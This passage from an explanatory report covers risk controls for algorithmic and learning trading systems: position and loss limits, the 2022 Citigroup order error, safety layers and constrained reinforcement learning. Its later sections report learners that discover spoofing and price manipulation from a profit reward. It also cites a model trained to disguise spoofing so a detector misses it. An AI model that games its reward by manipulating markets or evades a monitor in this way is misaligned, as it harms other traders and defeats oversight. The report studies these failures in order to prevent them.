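A firm with many different holdings can't add up shares in this way, so it often uses value at risk (VaR) instead. Xia and colleagues describe limits on VaR and on the share of a portfolio in any one stock or sector. A one-day VaR at 99% is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. For a full position in the example system, assuming a bell curve, it is 2.33 × €5,000, or about €11,600. Conditional VaR is the average loss on those worst days, here about €13,300. Both figures depend on estimates of price movements, so a portfolio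 looks safest after a long calm.

A daily limit also has the weakness of resetting every morning. The example system could lose €14,000 every trading day for a week, a total of €70,000, without reaching it. A drawdown limit covers losses that build up over several days because it measures the fall from the highest value the account has reached. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), a paper on agents that trade in prediction markets (where people bet on events), combines a drawdown limit with caps on each trade and on total exposure, and a stop-loss on each position. It also caps the money at stake on any one event, because several contracts can depend on the same outcome. When the drawdown passes its threshold, the system opens no new positions.

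### Counting orders that have not traded yet

Suppose the example system holds 3,000 shares and has buy orders for another 1,500 waiting in the order book. It now sends a buy order for 1,000. The order is within the largest permitted size. Added to the shares already held, it makes 4,000, which is also within the position limit. But if all the orders trade, the system will hold 5,500 shares. The check has to use the worst case:

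shares held + open buy orders + new buy order ≤ 5,000

3,000 + 1,500 + 1,000 = 5,500

The gateway should reject the order, and the largest buy order it could accept is 500 shares. The firm should not subtract open sell orders from open buy orders, because when the price drops, all the system's buy orders fill and its sell orders don't.

Article 15 requires firms to include every order in the count as soon as they send it. If the example system's count lagged by one second, the system could send 20 orders of 200 shares each in that time, and all 4,000 shares would go unchecked. An order that the firm has asked to cancel should stay in the count until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because it may still trade before then.

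Checking orders one at a time also lets a large order through in pieces. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of controls on trading agents, gives the example of a check that rejects one order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10 at the same price. A cap on the total prevents this.

The same problem arises whenever an algorithm splits a large instruction, the parent order, into smaller child orders. The fund in the earlier example wanted 48,000 shares and sent 240 orders of 200. If someone types 480,000 instead, the algorithm sends 2,400 orders of 200 shares, nearly a quarter of the day's volume. Each of them passes any sensible limit on order size, so only a check on the parent order detects the mistake. If the parent order is right but the algorithm fails to register its own purchases, it may keep buying after it has all 48,000 shares, which only a running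 total would detect. A similar failure happened at the US firm Knight Capital in 2012. ESMA expects checks on the parent order, each child order and the cumulative total.

A firm with several systems also needs limits that apply to all of them together. If eight copies of the example system trade the same share, each within its own limit, together they could hold 40,000 shares worth €2 million. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, includes findings about firms that relied on separate controls and never looked at them together, for instance when one customer sent excessive messages through several connections.

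### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who may change them

Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks, which traders can override, at lower thresholds. A limit that the trading desk can lift is not a hard block, even if a second person agrees to lift it. Traders may not get around a hard block by splitting the blocked order into smaller ones. Soft blocks should also alert the staff who monitor trading, and several in a row should prompt those staff to look for unusual activity.

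Soft blocks suit a person typing an order. An unattended system has nobody to read the warning, and if the program could dismiss it, a learner would soon find that doing so is profitable, so the warning has to go to a supervisor. Suppose the example system warns its supervisor when its position reaches 4,000 shares. In the runaway fault described earlier, it buys 4,000 shares a second and reaches the hard limit a quarter of a second after the warning. That is too soon for the supervisor to act, so the warning is useful only when a position builds up slowly.

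Changing a hard block should take longer than overriding a soft one. ESMA wants the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set the limits together, and wants risk management and compliance to take part in any revision. It also lists a change to risk thresholds as a reason to consider retesting the algorithm. Article 15 allows a firm to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. In the United States, FINRA found that some firms raised limits during the day without approval or a documented reason, and that some did not make sure temporary increases were reversed.

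### The Citigroup error of May 2022

In the best-documented failure of pre-trade controls in recent years, a person made a mistake and a preprogrammed algorithm, which did not learn, carried out the order as designed. The details come from the 2024 *Final Notices* of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness.

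On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million to hedge a client's trade. The tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order by hand. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth more than US$7,600, so the system created orders to sell 349 different companies' shares, worth US$444 billion in total.

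The trader checked the total, but a price feed had failed. The system used −1 in place of the index price, multiplied it by 58 million and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which matched what the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the list. One of these applied to baskets above US$100 million, but the missing price had disabled its calculation, and its message was "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the total value of a basket). A final confirmation window then showed the remaining total of about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

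| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | not given | US$58 million |
| Entered | 349 | US$444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | US$248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | US$7 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | US$189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | US$163 billion |
| Sold | 283, in part | US$1.4 billion |

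The algorithm targeted the day's average price, so it sold the shares slowly in small pieces, which limited the damage. The trader noticed a wrong position at 09:07 and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold 24 times what the trader intended. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost US$48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

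Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at US$4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order. The London desk had a hard block of US$2 billion on each share, but with 349 shares in the basket, orders worth up to US$698 billion could pass that check. Citigroup also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but applied it only to orders that bypassed its algorithms. According to the FCA, this block would also have stopped every order had it covered the basket.

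Within two weeks Citigroup gave the London desk the US$4 billion basket limit, cut the limit per share to US$250 million and extended the volume check. The new basket limit is about 69 times the size of the basket that the trader meant to sell, so it would not have stopped an order with one extra zero, for US$580 million. A hard block must allow the largest legitimate order on the desk, so it catches only enormous mistakes. Catching smaller ones depends on people reading the soft blocks.

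The PRA also described an earlier loss. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its limit of €20 million. Staff saw only the rejected buy order and got around the limit by splitting the order in two, sending a first part of 2 million shares with no price limit. The matching sale never went out, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost US$2.7 million.

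ESMA's 2026 guidance grew out of a review of pre-trade controls that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which coincided with sales by Citigroup. Weak controls remain a problem in London, where the Financial Conduct Authority told wholesale banks in November 2026 to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after failures that led to unintended positions, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*.

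### Fixed limits and limits that adjust themselves

One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, and nobody reviewed it until after the error on 2 May 2022. The control suspended only eight orders that day, and the FCA found that a 5% setting would have suspended more. A limit that adjusted to volatility would have tightened again when the markets calmed.

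ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure the impact of their orders during the day and update their controls in response, where feasible. In the example system, if the daily standard deviation doubles to 4%, a full position can lose €10,000 on an ordinary bad day, and the loss limit covers only one and a half standard deviations. An automatic rule would then cut the position limit to 2,500 shares to restore the original margin.

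The same rule would raise the limit to 10,000 shares if the standard deviation fell to 1%, so the system would hold its largest positions just before a calm period ended. The system's own behaviour can also change an adjusting limit. If the limit grows with the volume traded in the market, the system raises it by trading more.

Price collars need some adjustment, whatever the firm decides about its other limits. If the firm fixed the example system's 1% collar around the opening price, the share price would move outside it on most days. A collar around the latest price avoids this, but the system's own orders can move it. Five purchases, each pushing the price up by 0.9%, would take the share from €50 to about €52.29, and every order would pass. Article 15 therefore requires collars to work over a period as well as order by order. FINRA suggests measuring the effect of child orders against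 the price when the first one was sent.

A sensible compromise is to let code tighten limits but only people loosen them, with an expiry date on every temporary increase. But in a volatile market, the system may withdraw its quotes just when other traders need them, until someone approves a wider limit.

ESMA recommends that firms test controls after each recalibration. This is impractical if the limits change every minute, so the firm has to test the rule that changes them and cap how far it can move them. The firm should also record how often each limit triggers, as ESMA expects. A limit may be too loose if it never triggers, and people learn to ignore one that triggers every hour.

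### Where the checks run

A developer can write the limits into the trading algorithm or place them in separate code between the algorithm and the market. An algorithm with built-in limits can adjust before it reaches them, for example by lowering its quotes when it can buy only 500 more shares. ESMA encourages firms to hard-code their hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, and accepts that quoting algorithms may contain their own controls. But a fault in the algorithm can disable a check in the same code, and a check inside one algorithm does not count another algorithm's orders.

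A separate gateway doesn't share those weaknesses. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The regulator found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, although some had not clearly defined who was responsible for them.

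A separate copy of the limits matters more for a learning system, because a learned policy has no line of code where a developer could write a limit. Developers can discourage breaches during training or add a safety layer that changes a forbidden action into an allowed one, but the gateway should still reject a bad order whatever the policy has learned.

The same holds for LLM agents. *Beyond Forecasting* keeps its five limits in ordinary code rather than in the agent's instructions, citing earlier findings that instructions about risk do not reliably restrain a language model. Code also gives a definite reason for each rejection, which an auditor can check. Some prototypes use a language model to translate a written risk policy into executable limits. Xia and colleagues warn that this translation can vary from one run to the next, in the layer that most needs to be predictable. A person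 should therefore check the resulting numbers, and the firm should then freeze them.

Many trading agents have no separate check on their orders. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined LLM agents that trade options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a price fixed in advance. Of the 22 systems able to place orders, 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model, and 4 calculated and enforced a maximum loss before entering a trade. The sample includes many small open-source projects, so it is weak evidence about banks.

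A check that runs as separate code can still share a weakness with the trading system. If both read the same price feed and the feed freezes, the price collar stays centred on the old price and approves quotes based on it. FINRA recommends a substitute source, such as the last sale or the previous close. When no reliable price is available, a check should reject the order. Citigroup's system instead let the trader dismiss a warning about a basket, even though it had never calculated the basket's value.

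### Harmful trading within the limits

A gateway checks each order and the running totals against set limits, but some harmful conduct consists of orders that pass every check. In a wash trade, for example, the same owner is on both sides, so the shares do not really change hands, but other traders see activity that looks genuine. The Standard's *SFC fines Bright Smart Securities $2.8m for internal control failures* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator fined the broker HK$2.8 million after clients made 1,021 pairs of such trades between November 2023 and September 2025. The broker began intercepting them before execution in March 2024, but staff had to step in by hand, and only after a second instance. It also counted all of an account's wash trades in one day as a single instance, so a client could make many pairs in a day without being stopped.

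Wash trades through one account are easier to prevent than spoofing, because code can reject an order that would trade against the same owner's waiting order. In the earlier example of spoofing, the system placed a large buy order to push up the price, sold its 2,000 shares and cancelled the buy order. A limit on order size might reject that order, but the system could instead place three buy orders of 1,000 shares each at €49.98. Each order is within the size limit and the price collar, and the worst-case position of exactly 5,000 shares is also allowed. The loss limit wouldn't stop the system either, because the spoofing makes a profit.

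Cancelled orders alone don't prove spoofing, because honest market makers also cancel orders all day as prices move. Spoofing means placing orders without intending to trade on them, and no field in an order records intention. A self-adapting system has no intention in the ordinary sense, so the only evidence is the pattern of its trading. RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance for market manipulation in addition to the pre-trade controls, and FINRA has found that some firms failed to review their trades for it.

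Tighter limits would reduce the harm but also restrict honest trading. With a position limit of 2,500 shares, the system in this example could place buy orders for only 500 shares, whether the orders were misleading or honest.

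## Teaching the system to stay within its limits

A gateway stops a bad order without changing the policy that proposed it. If the example system may buy 500 shares and its policy proposes to buy 1,000, the gateway rejects the order, and a twentieth of a second later the policy may propose it again. The system stays within its limit but does no useful trading. Developers can avoid this by building the limits into training. They can penalize the learner for each breach, have the training algorithm hold the average breach below a bound, or add a safety layer that corrects forbidden actions. These methods need a limit already written as a number. No such number captures spoofing, so for that developers have to look at the reward itself.

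### Charging the learner for breaches

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − p × (shares beyond the limit)

Here p is the penalty in euros per share. Suppose the example system holds 5,000 shares, its position limit, and estimates that buying 1,000 more would earn €300, or €0.30 a share. With a penalty of €0.20 a share, the breach costs €200 and still leaves €100 of profit, so the learner breaks the limit. A penalty above €0.30 turns the breach into a loss. If the estimated profit then doubles to €600, the breach is profitable again at any penalty below €0.60.

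A penalty keeps the system within the limit only while it is larger than the expected profit from breaking the limit, and only once the learner has estimated both the penalty and the profit correctly.

Setting the penalty so high that no plausible profit would cover it, say at €100 a share, creates problems in training. The learner discovers the penalty only by breaking the limit, which is safe only in a simulator. A breach of 1,000 shares would also produce a reward of about −€100,000, when an ordinary step brings perhaps €20. With a learning rate of 0.1, that result would move an entry in the Q-learning table by about 10,000. In a neural network, the correction would also lower the estimates for similar states, such as a position of 4,500 shares, and the system might stop buying long before it had to. The size of rewards can matter even without penalties. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to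 Spoof*, trained the same learner twice in a simulated stock market. It earned an average of $405 a day with scaled rewards and lost an average of $58 a day with unscaled ones, possibly because large early rewards distorted its choices.

Some adjustments to the reward cannot enforce a limit. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, train a market maker that places orders at several prices while controlling its position. They speed up training with potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer gives every state a score Φ, and each step adds γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward. Suppose Φ is −200 when the system is 1,000 shares over its limit and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. Going over the limit then lowers the reward by €200, but coming back raises it by €200, so the breach carries no net penalty. To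 enforce a limit, a penalty must not be refunded when the system comes back within it.

### Bounding the average breach

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the breaches out of the reward and counts them separately, as a cost. In the example, the cost is the number of shares beyond the limit. The training problem becomes:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs, and d is the bound. Training algorithms commonly solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a price on the cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

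maximise E[total reward] − λ × (E[total cost] − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

The step size η sets how quickly the price moves. The price rises when breaches exceed the bound and drops when they fall below it, so nobody has to know in advance that a breach is worth €0.30 a share.

Suppose the bound is an average of 10 shares over the limit, η is 0.0001, and each round of training covers one simulated day. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the learner finds its best policy for the current price before each adjustment.

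| Round | λ (€ a share) | Breach pays? | Shares over the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | Yes | 1,000 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 0.299 | Yes | 1,000 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.398 | No | 0 | 0.397 |
| … | falls by 0.001 a round | No | 0 | … |
| 101 | 0.300 | No | 0 | 0.299 |
| 102 | 0.299 | Yes | 1,000 | 0.398 |

From round 2 on, the pattern repeats every 100 rounds, with one breach of 1,000 shares and 99 days without any. The average breach is 10 shares a day, exactly what the bound allows. The training has therefore met its constraint, but the result does not meet the needs of a firm whose risk manager will not accept a position of 6,000 shares on any day.

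Even with d set to zero, the system can still break its limit in live trading. The number of shares over the limit is never negative, so a true average of zero would mean no breaches, but the algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of runs in one simulated market. A breach that never happened in 10,000 simulated days can still happen on a real day that resembles none of them. If the promised profit doubles to €0.60 a share just after round 2, the system breaks the limit in three more rounds before λ passes €0.60. In live trading those would be real breaches, and if the firm has frozen the policy, λ doesn't move and the breaches continue.

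A bound on conditional VaR, the average of the worst outcomes, is stricter. In the example, the system is 1,000 shares over the limit on the worst 1% of days, so a bound of 10 shares on the average breach over those days would rule the policy out. The bound would still allow a breach of 1,000 shares on one day in 10,000. Zhang (2025) points out in *Tail-Safe Hedging* that typical safe reinforcement learning methods enforce constraints in the long run, on average or through learned substitutes, which leaves some risk of a breach during exploration or when the market changes.

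### Replacing a forbidden action

A safety layer takes the action that the policy proposes and finds the nearest one that the limits allow. If u₀ is the proposed purchase and u the purchase that the system makes, the layer solves:

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to shares held + open buy orders + u ≤ 5,000

In the earlier case, the system holds 3,000 shares and has 1,500 in open buy orders, which leaves room for 500 more. The policy proposes to buy 1,000. Buying 400 would give a squared distance of 360,000, and buying 500 gives 250,000, the smallest value the limit allows. The layer therefore sends an order for 500 shares, whereas the gateway would have rejected the whole 1,000-share order.

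This limit holds at every step, whatever the policy has learned, and it holds during random exploration too. The three methods differ most when the market offers more than the developers expected:

| Method | Guarantee | If the promised profit doubles to €0.60 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of €0.35 a share | No breach expected to earn less than €0.35 a share | The system breaks the limit until somebody raises the penalty |
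| Bound on the average | Average breach below d in the markets used for training | The system breaks the limit until training has raised λ above €0.60 |
| Safety layer | No breach at any step, if an allowed action exists and the layer's data are correct | The system buys up to the limit and no further |

Sometimes the system has no allowed action. Suppose it holds 3,000 shares with no open orders, and an automatic rule halves the position limit to 2,500 because volatility has doubled. The system now has to sell 500 shares at once. If another rule caps its sales at 200 shares a step, it can't satisfy both rules, and the developers must have decided beforehand which one takes priority.

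The nearest allowed action may also be a bad one. If the 1,000 shares were one half of a hedge, cutting the purchase to 500 leaves the other half exposed. Citigroup lost money this way in 2018, when its purchase went out without the matching sale. A layer for several instruments therefore has to correct all the legs of a trade together, and developers have to choose how much weight to give a change in each leg when measuring which allowed trade is nearest.

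Developers can combine penalties and fixed limits in the same system. In *TT-DAC-PS*, Zaznov, Badii and colleagues (2026) train a program to sell large holdings of shares. Its reward at each step is the proportional fall in U = E + λV, where E is the expected cost of selling the remaining shares, V measures the risk that the price moves in the meantime, and λ here is a fixed weight. The program can therefore accept more risk to reduce cost, but it cannot exceed a cap on the volume sold in each step, even when it varies its actions at random to explore. In simulations using order-book data for ten US stocks, it sold at a lower average cost than standard schedules and other learning programs. Penalizing risk while enforcing fixed limits seems sensible for most trading systems, because a firm can accept more or less risk but must not exceed its position limit.

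### Control barrier functions

The plain safety layer lets a system run at full speed until it reaches its limit. A control barrier function makes it slow down earlier. The function, written h, measures how much room is left. It is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the position limit, h = 5,000 − shares held − open buy orders, which is 500 in the example. The layer then allows only actions that satisfy:

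h(next step) ≥ (1 − k) × h(now)

The setting k lies between 0 and 1, and k = 1 gives the ordinary limit. With k = 0.5, the system may use at most half of the remaining room in one step, so the layer cuts the proposed purchase of 1,000 shares to 250. In the next step the system can buy at most 125. Because each step leaves at least half of the remaining room unused, h never falls below zero if it starts above zero.

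Barrier functions help only modestly with position limits, because the system controls its own orders. They are more useful for loss limits, because the market can also move the system closer to those. Let h be €15,000 minus the day's loss. On a full position, a fall of ten cents costs €500. If the price can fall by at most ten cents between two decisions, the layer stays safe by always keeping another €500 in reserve. Zhang proves a general version, in which the reserve must be at least as large as the effect of the largest possible surprise. Someone has to specify that largest surprise. The 10% price jump in the earlier example costs €25,000 on a full position, which no reserve inside a €15,000 limit can absorb.

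Zhang's system, Tail-Safe, combines such a layer with a learner that hedges derivatives exposed to both the S&P 500 and its volatility. The learner minimises conditional VaR, so its training concentrates on the worst outcomes, starting with the worst 10% and narrowing towards the worst 2.5%. At every step, the safety layer takes the learner's trade and finds the closest one that keeps the portfolio near its target exposure, respects caps on the size of trades and on how fast they change, and agrees in direction with a set of signals. If no trade meets all the conditions, the layer may break one by a small amount, called slack, which incurs a heavy penalty.

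Tail-Safe made the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes less bad than the safety layer alone did, and left the middle of the range much the same. When Zhang replaced the focus on bad outcomes with average reward, the layer still enforced the limits, but the worst outcomes no longer improved consistently. Without the signal check and the tightening of limits near expiry, losses near expiry were larger and there were more steps at which no trade met all the conditions. Zhang reports only whether results were better or worse, so the comparisons show which parts of the design help but not by how much.

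Zhang reports no breaches of the hard limits whenever the layer found a trade without slack. This follows from the mathematics and would hold for any learner, so how often such a trade existed is more informative. Zhang describes failures as rare, but the markets were all synthetic, with no news, hidden orders, queues of competing orders at each price or traders trying to exploit the system. The layer also predicts the next state with a simplified local model, so its guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

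The layer records which rule changed each trade and by how much, so a firm can tell an auditor that, for example, the leverage limit reduced an order. The record doesn't show why the policy proposed the original trade. The layer must also be fast. Zhang suggests an alert when the slowest 5% of calculations take more than 20 milliseconds. Such a delay would matter to the example system, which sends an order every 50 milliseconds, but checking its position limit takes only a subtraction.

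### Telling the learner what the layer did

When a safety layer changes an action, the learner has to receive the changed action together with the reward. Suppose the table holds 12 for "buy 1,000" and 11 for "buy 500". The policy proposes 1,000, the layer cuts the order to 500, and the reward is −20. The new state is the same as in the earlier Q-learning example, where this result lowered an entry from 12 to 10.15.

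If the program records the proposed action, it enters 10.15 under "buy 1,000", which was never carried out. "Buy 500" keeps its value of 11 and becomes the preferred action, even though buying 500 has just lost money. If the program records the executed action instead, the value for "buy 500" falls from 11 to 9.25.

The program can also make the opposite error. If the layer cuts an order from 1,000 to 500 and buying 500 works well, the program credits "buy 1,000", and the policy keeps proposing orders that only the layer makes acceptable. The firm may not notice until it raises the limit or moves the policy to a system with a different layer, and the orders for 1,000 go out.

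Tail-Safe stores the corrected trade with its reward, and subtracts a penalty whenever the layer needed slack or its calculation failed. This steers the learner away from situations with no safe way out. A developer could also add a small penalty for every correction, so that the policy learns to propose allowed actions. The drawbacks of penalties matter less here, because the layer still enforces the limit if the penalty is too small. A policy can stop proposing safe actions after the firm retrains it, so the layer has to stay in place.

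### Rewards that leave something out

A system can respect every limit and still do harm because its reward leaves out part of what its developers want. Researchers call such a reward misspecified. The example system's reward is its profit over ten seconds, with its shares valued at the midpoint. Suppose it holds 2,000 shares and raises its own buy price from €49.99 to €50.00, making it the highest buyer. The midpoint rises by half a cent, and the reward goes up by €10 although nobody has traded. Developers can prevent this by leaving the system's own orders out of the midpoint calculation. In Byrd's simulations, the basic reward counted a gain or loss only when the learner sold its shares, so that reward alone did not penalize keeping a losing position.

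Researchers have studied spoofing more closely than any other misspecification in trading. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (*Learning Unfair Trading*, 2015) built an early reinforcement-learning model of it to study what encourages traders to manipulate. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, 2026) point out that the learner in this model was given manipulative actions and learned when to use them. Such a model shows when manipulation is profitable, but not whether a learner would discover it on its own.

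Byrd tested that directly. The simulated market had 1,000 traders with private valuations of a share and 10 fast ones that predicted the price from the order book. Byrd's learner could buy, sell, place a waiting buy order, cancel, or do nothing, and it received its profit minus small costs. None of the actions was forbidden or labelled as manipulation. Byrd first trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using sequences of 20 order actions from a hand-written spoofing program and from honest traders. The network gives each sequence a reading between 0 and 1. Byrd then compared four versions of the learner:

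| Learner | Average detector reading | Learner's average profit | Average result of traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting orders or cancellations | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions available | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, rewards scaled by the detector | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, choices re-ranked by the detector | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

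When the learner could take any action and was rewarded only for profit, it learned to spoof, and its profit came mainly from traders who relied on the order book.

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas reached a similar result mathematically instead of by simulating one learner. Their market maker observes its own position and whether the order book leans towards buyers or sellers, then chooses among ordinary actions, such as small and large orders on either side. Its reward is its profit minus a penalty that grows with the square of its position. The researchers calculated the best policy, so the result applies to any algorithm that learns well enough to find it. For a range of penalties, the best policy included manipulative sequences of orders. Manipulation became more common as the penalty fell and the market maker became more tolerant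 of risk. In an extension with two learning market makers, the two sometimes coordinated their spoofing.

A learner can manipulate a price by trading as well as by spoofing, which misleads people with orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a learner in a simulated market where its own trades moved the price. It had to begin and end with no shares, so it could not profit just from a rising market. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the price model but had to estimate the parameters from the same amount of data. At intermediate volatility the learner found profitable manipulation without a model of the market, and did better than the conventional method. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility neither found profitable manipulation because the noise hid the effect of the trades.

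A gateway that checks orders would miss manipulation through other channels. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) extends the question to trading agents that also use a language model and might influence market sentiment with text.

### Training manipulation out

The most reliable remedy in Byrd's experiments was to remove the actions that spoofing requires. The restricted learner could trade only at immediately available prices, and the detector's reading stayed at zero. This restriction could suit a fund that buys a few shares a day, but it would not work for the example system, which has to place and cancel waiting orders to make a market.

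Byrd's other remedies keep all the actions and use the detector during training. One scales the reward for a profitable sale:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − detector reading)

Suppose an honest sale of 2,000 shares earns €20 and a sale helped by a misleading order earns €40. A reading of 0.9 for the misleading sequence cuts its reward to €4, less than the honest sale earns. A reading of 0.4 cuts it only to €24, so spoofing still earns more. Like a fixed penalty, this method deters spoofing only up to a certain profit.

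The re-ranking method acts before the trade. For each action the learner could take next, it calculates what the detector's reading would be and multiplies the action's estimated value by one minus that reading. This makes suspicious actions less likely to be chosen when their estimated values are positive, but more likely when they are negative, which a firm would need to fix. For example, an estimated value of −10 and a reading of 0.9 give a product of −1, which raises the suspicious action's ranking.

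Byrd concludes that the guided learners remained profitable without learning to spoof, but the figures leave room for doubt. A hand-written honest strategy earned $517, and the guided learners earned about forty times as much. The traders who read the order book still lost more than $80,000 on average, about 47 times what they lost to the restricted learner. Byrd attributes the extra profit to the wider choice of actions. The guided learners may also have found a harmful way of trading that the detector was not trained to recognise, since its training was based on one hand-written spoofing program. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together.

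Training with a detector can also teach a system to evade it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, reviews an experiment in which a generative model learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making. According to Byrd, the researchers trained that model against a detector. A firm that trains with a detector should therefore check the result with another that was not used in training.

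The model of Cartea and colleagues suggests a remedy that needs no detector, which is to charge the system for the position it holds. García Arenas's Oxford thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (2025), extends that work and proves that above a certain charge the best policy contains no manipulation, because a large misleading order may trade by accident. If the charge is €10 for holding 1,000 shares, it is €40 for 2,000 and €250 for 5,000, so an unwanted purchase soon costs more than the deception could earn. With a very high charge, however, the best policy is to sell everything and stop quoting. The proof gives a charge high enough to prevent manipulation, but does not establish that a market maker could still do its job at that level.

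In this model, lowering the position charge can make the system manipulate the market. A trading desk might lower it to earn more and treat the change as a matter of risk alone, so compliance staff have a reason to review it too.

García Arenas also offers a way to assess intention. His model calculates how much the market maker expects to earn if its large order trades and if it does not. He calls the sequence spoofing only when the market maker expects to earn more if the order does not trade. In other cases the market maker gains from the trade because it expects to resell the shares quickly at a profit. A firm that stores its learner's value estimates could make the same comparison, and would then have evidence that an outsider with only the order records lacks.

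The comparison could matter in law. The US definition of spoofing in futures markets requires an intent to cancel orders, and under official guidance reckless trading does not qualify. Byrd infers that a learner's unintended spoofing might not break that rule. García Arenas argues that sending a misleading signal is consistent with the conduct that EU market-abuse rules and US securities law prohibit.

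LLM agents are trained differently, and so far they have behaved differently. Nandi and colleagues gave two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate tasks in a simulated order book, with one decision a minute for twelve minutes. Across 1,680 sessions, no spoofing pattern triggered an alert. Every alert came from an agent accidentally trading with its own waiting order. Without a check on its orders, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Adding one sentence about conduct reduced that to 2 of 30, with no detectable loss of trades. With the same sentence, Haiku made about a fifth fewer trades and showed no detectable benefit, since it had rarely traded with itself.

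Checks on each order and on the total eliminated these self-trades but reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders that the checks rejected, 63 broke a rule on how many price levels an agent may use, and only 16 would have been self-trades. When the researchers asked Sonnet outright to design spoofing strategies, it refused in all 240 rounds. These agents did not learn from profits between sessions, so the findings are weak evidence of what would happen if a firm trained such a model on its trading results.

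### From simulated markets to real ones

The simulations show that a learner can manipulate a market without knowing what manipulation is. Ordinary actions and a reward for profit are enough, if manipulation is profitable in that market. There is some evidence that it is profitable in real markets. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange, based on data that identified individual traders, in which spoofers made substantial extra profits. Byrd notes that the US futures regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them with a $920 million settlement.

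Real order books also show the reaction that spoofing depends on. Cartea and colleagues examined Nasdaq data for April 2023. In Apple's shares, market orders to buy arrived 0.525 times a second when the book leaned towards buyers and 0.060 times a second when it leaned towards sellers. Their conditions for learned spoofing held in all six stocks they tested. But the leans in these data may reflect real news, and traders might react less to a lean that one participant had created.

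The model first assumes that a large order always tilts the book. When the researchers relaxed this assumption, the conditions for Cisco and Intel held only if the share of large orders that failed to tilt the book stayed within a limit, which ranged from 4% to 20% depending on how often the system made decisions. Spoofing might not be profitable in those stocks.

Simulated traders are also easier to fool than real ones. Byrd's ten order-book traders kept reacting to the book however much they lost, while a real firm would change its program or stop trading. The learner's reward didn't account for fines or the risk that an exchange would cut off its access. Tsaknaki and colleagues assumed a price response that makes manipulation possible. Manipulation would not be possible if a trade's lasting effect on the price were proportional to its size, as standard theory requires.

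*The Agentic Regulator* concludes from the simulation studies that spoofing by agents arises often. It did in the experiments, but several were designed to produce spoofing, so they cannot show how often a firm's system would learn to spoof. The result at high volatility suggests that noise alone would prevent some learners from discovering manipulation. But a large firm has far more data than the learners in these studies, some of which trained for only ten simulated days.

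Better evidence would come from the order records of real exchanges. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, train a neural network on such records from cryptocurrency exchanges. The network uses the size of new orders and their distance from the best price to predict how the price will move. A firm could use a similar model to make its simulator react more like the market its learner will trade in, and then test whether the learner still finds manipulation profitable in the simulator.

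## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

After training, a firm has to decide whether to let the system trade. RTS 6 requires tests before release and again after every material change. Firms usually test in stages, each closer to real trading than the one before:

| Test | Source of prices | Do the system's orders move the market? | Money at risk |
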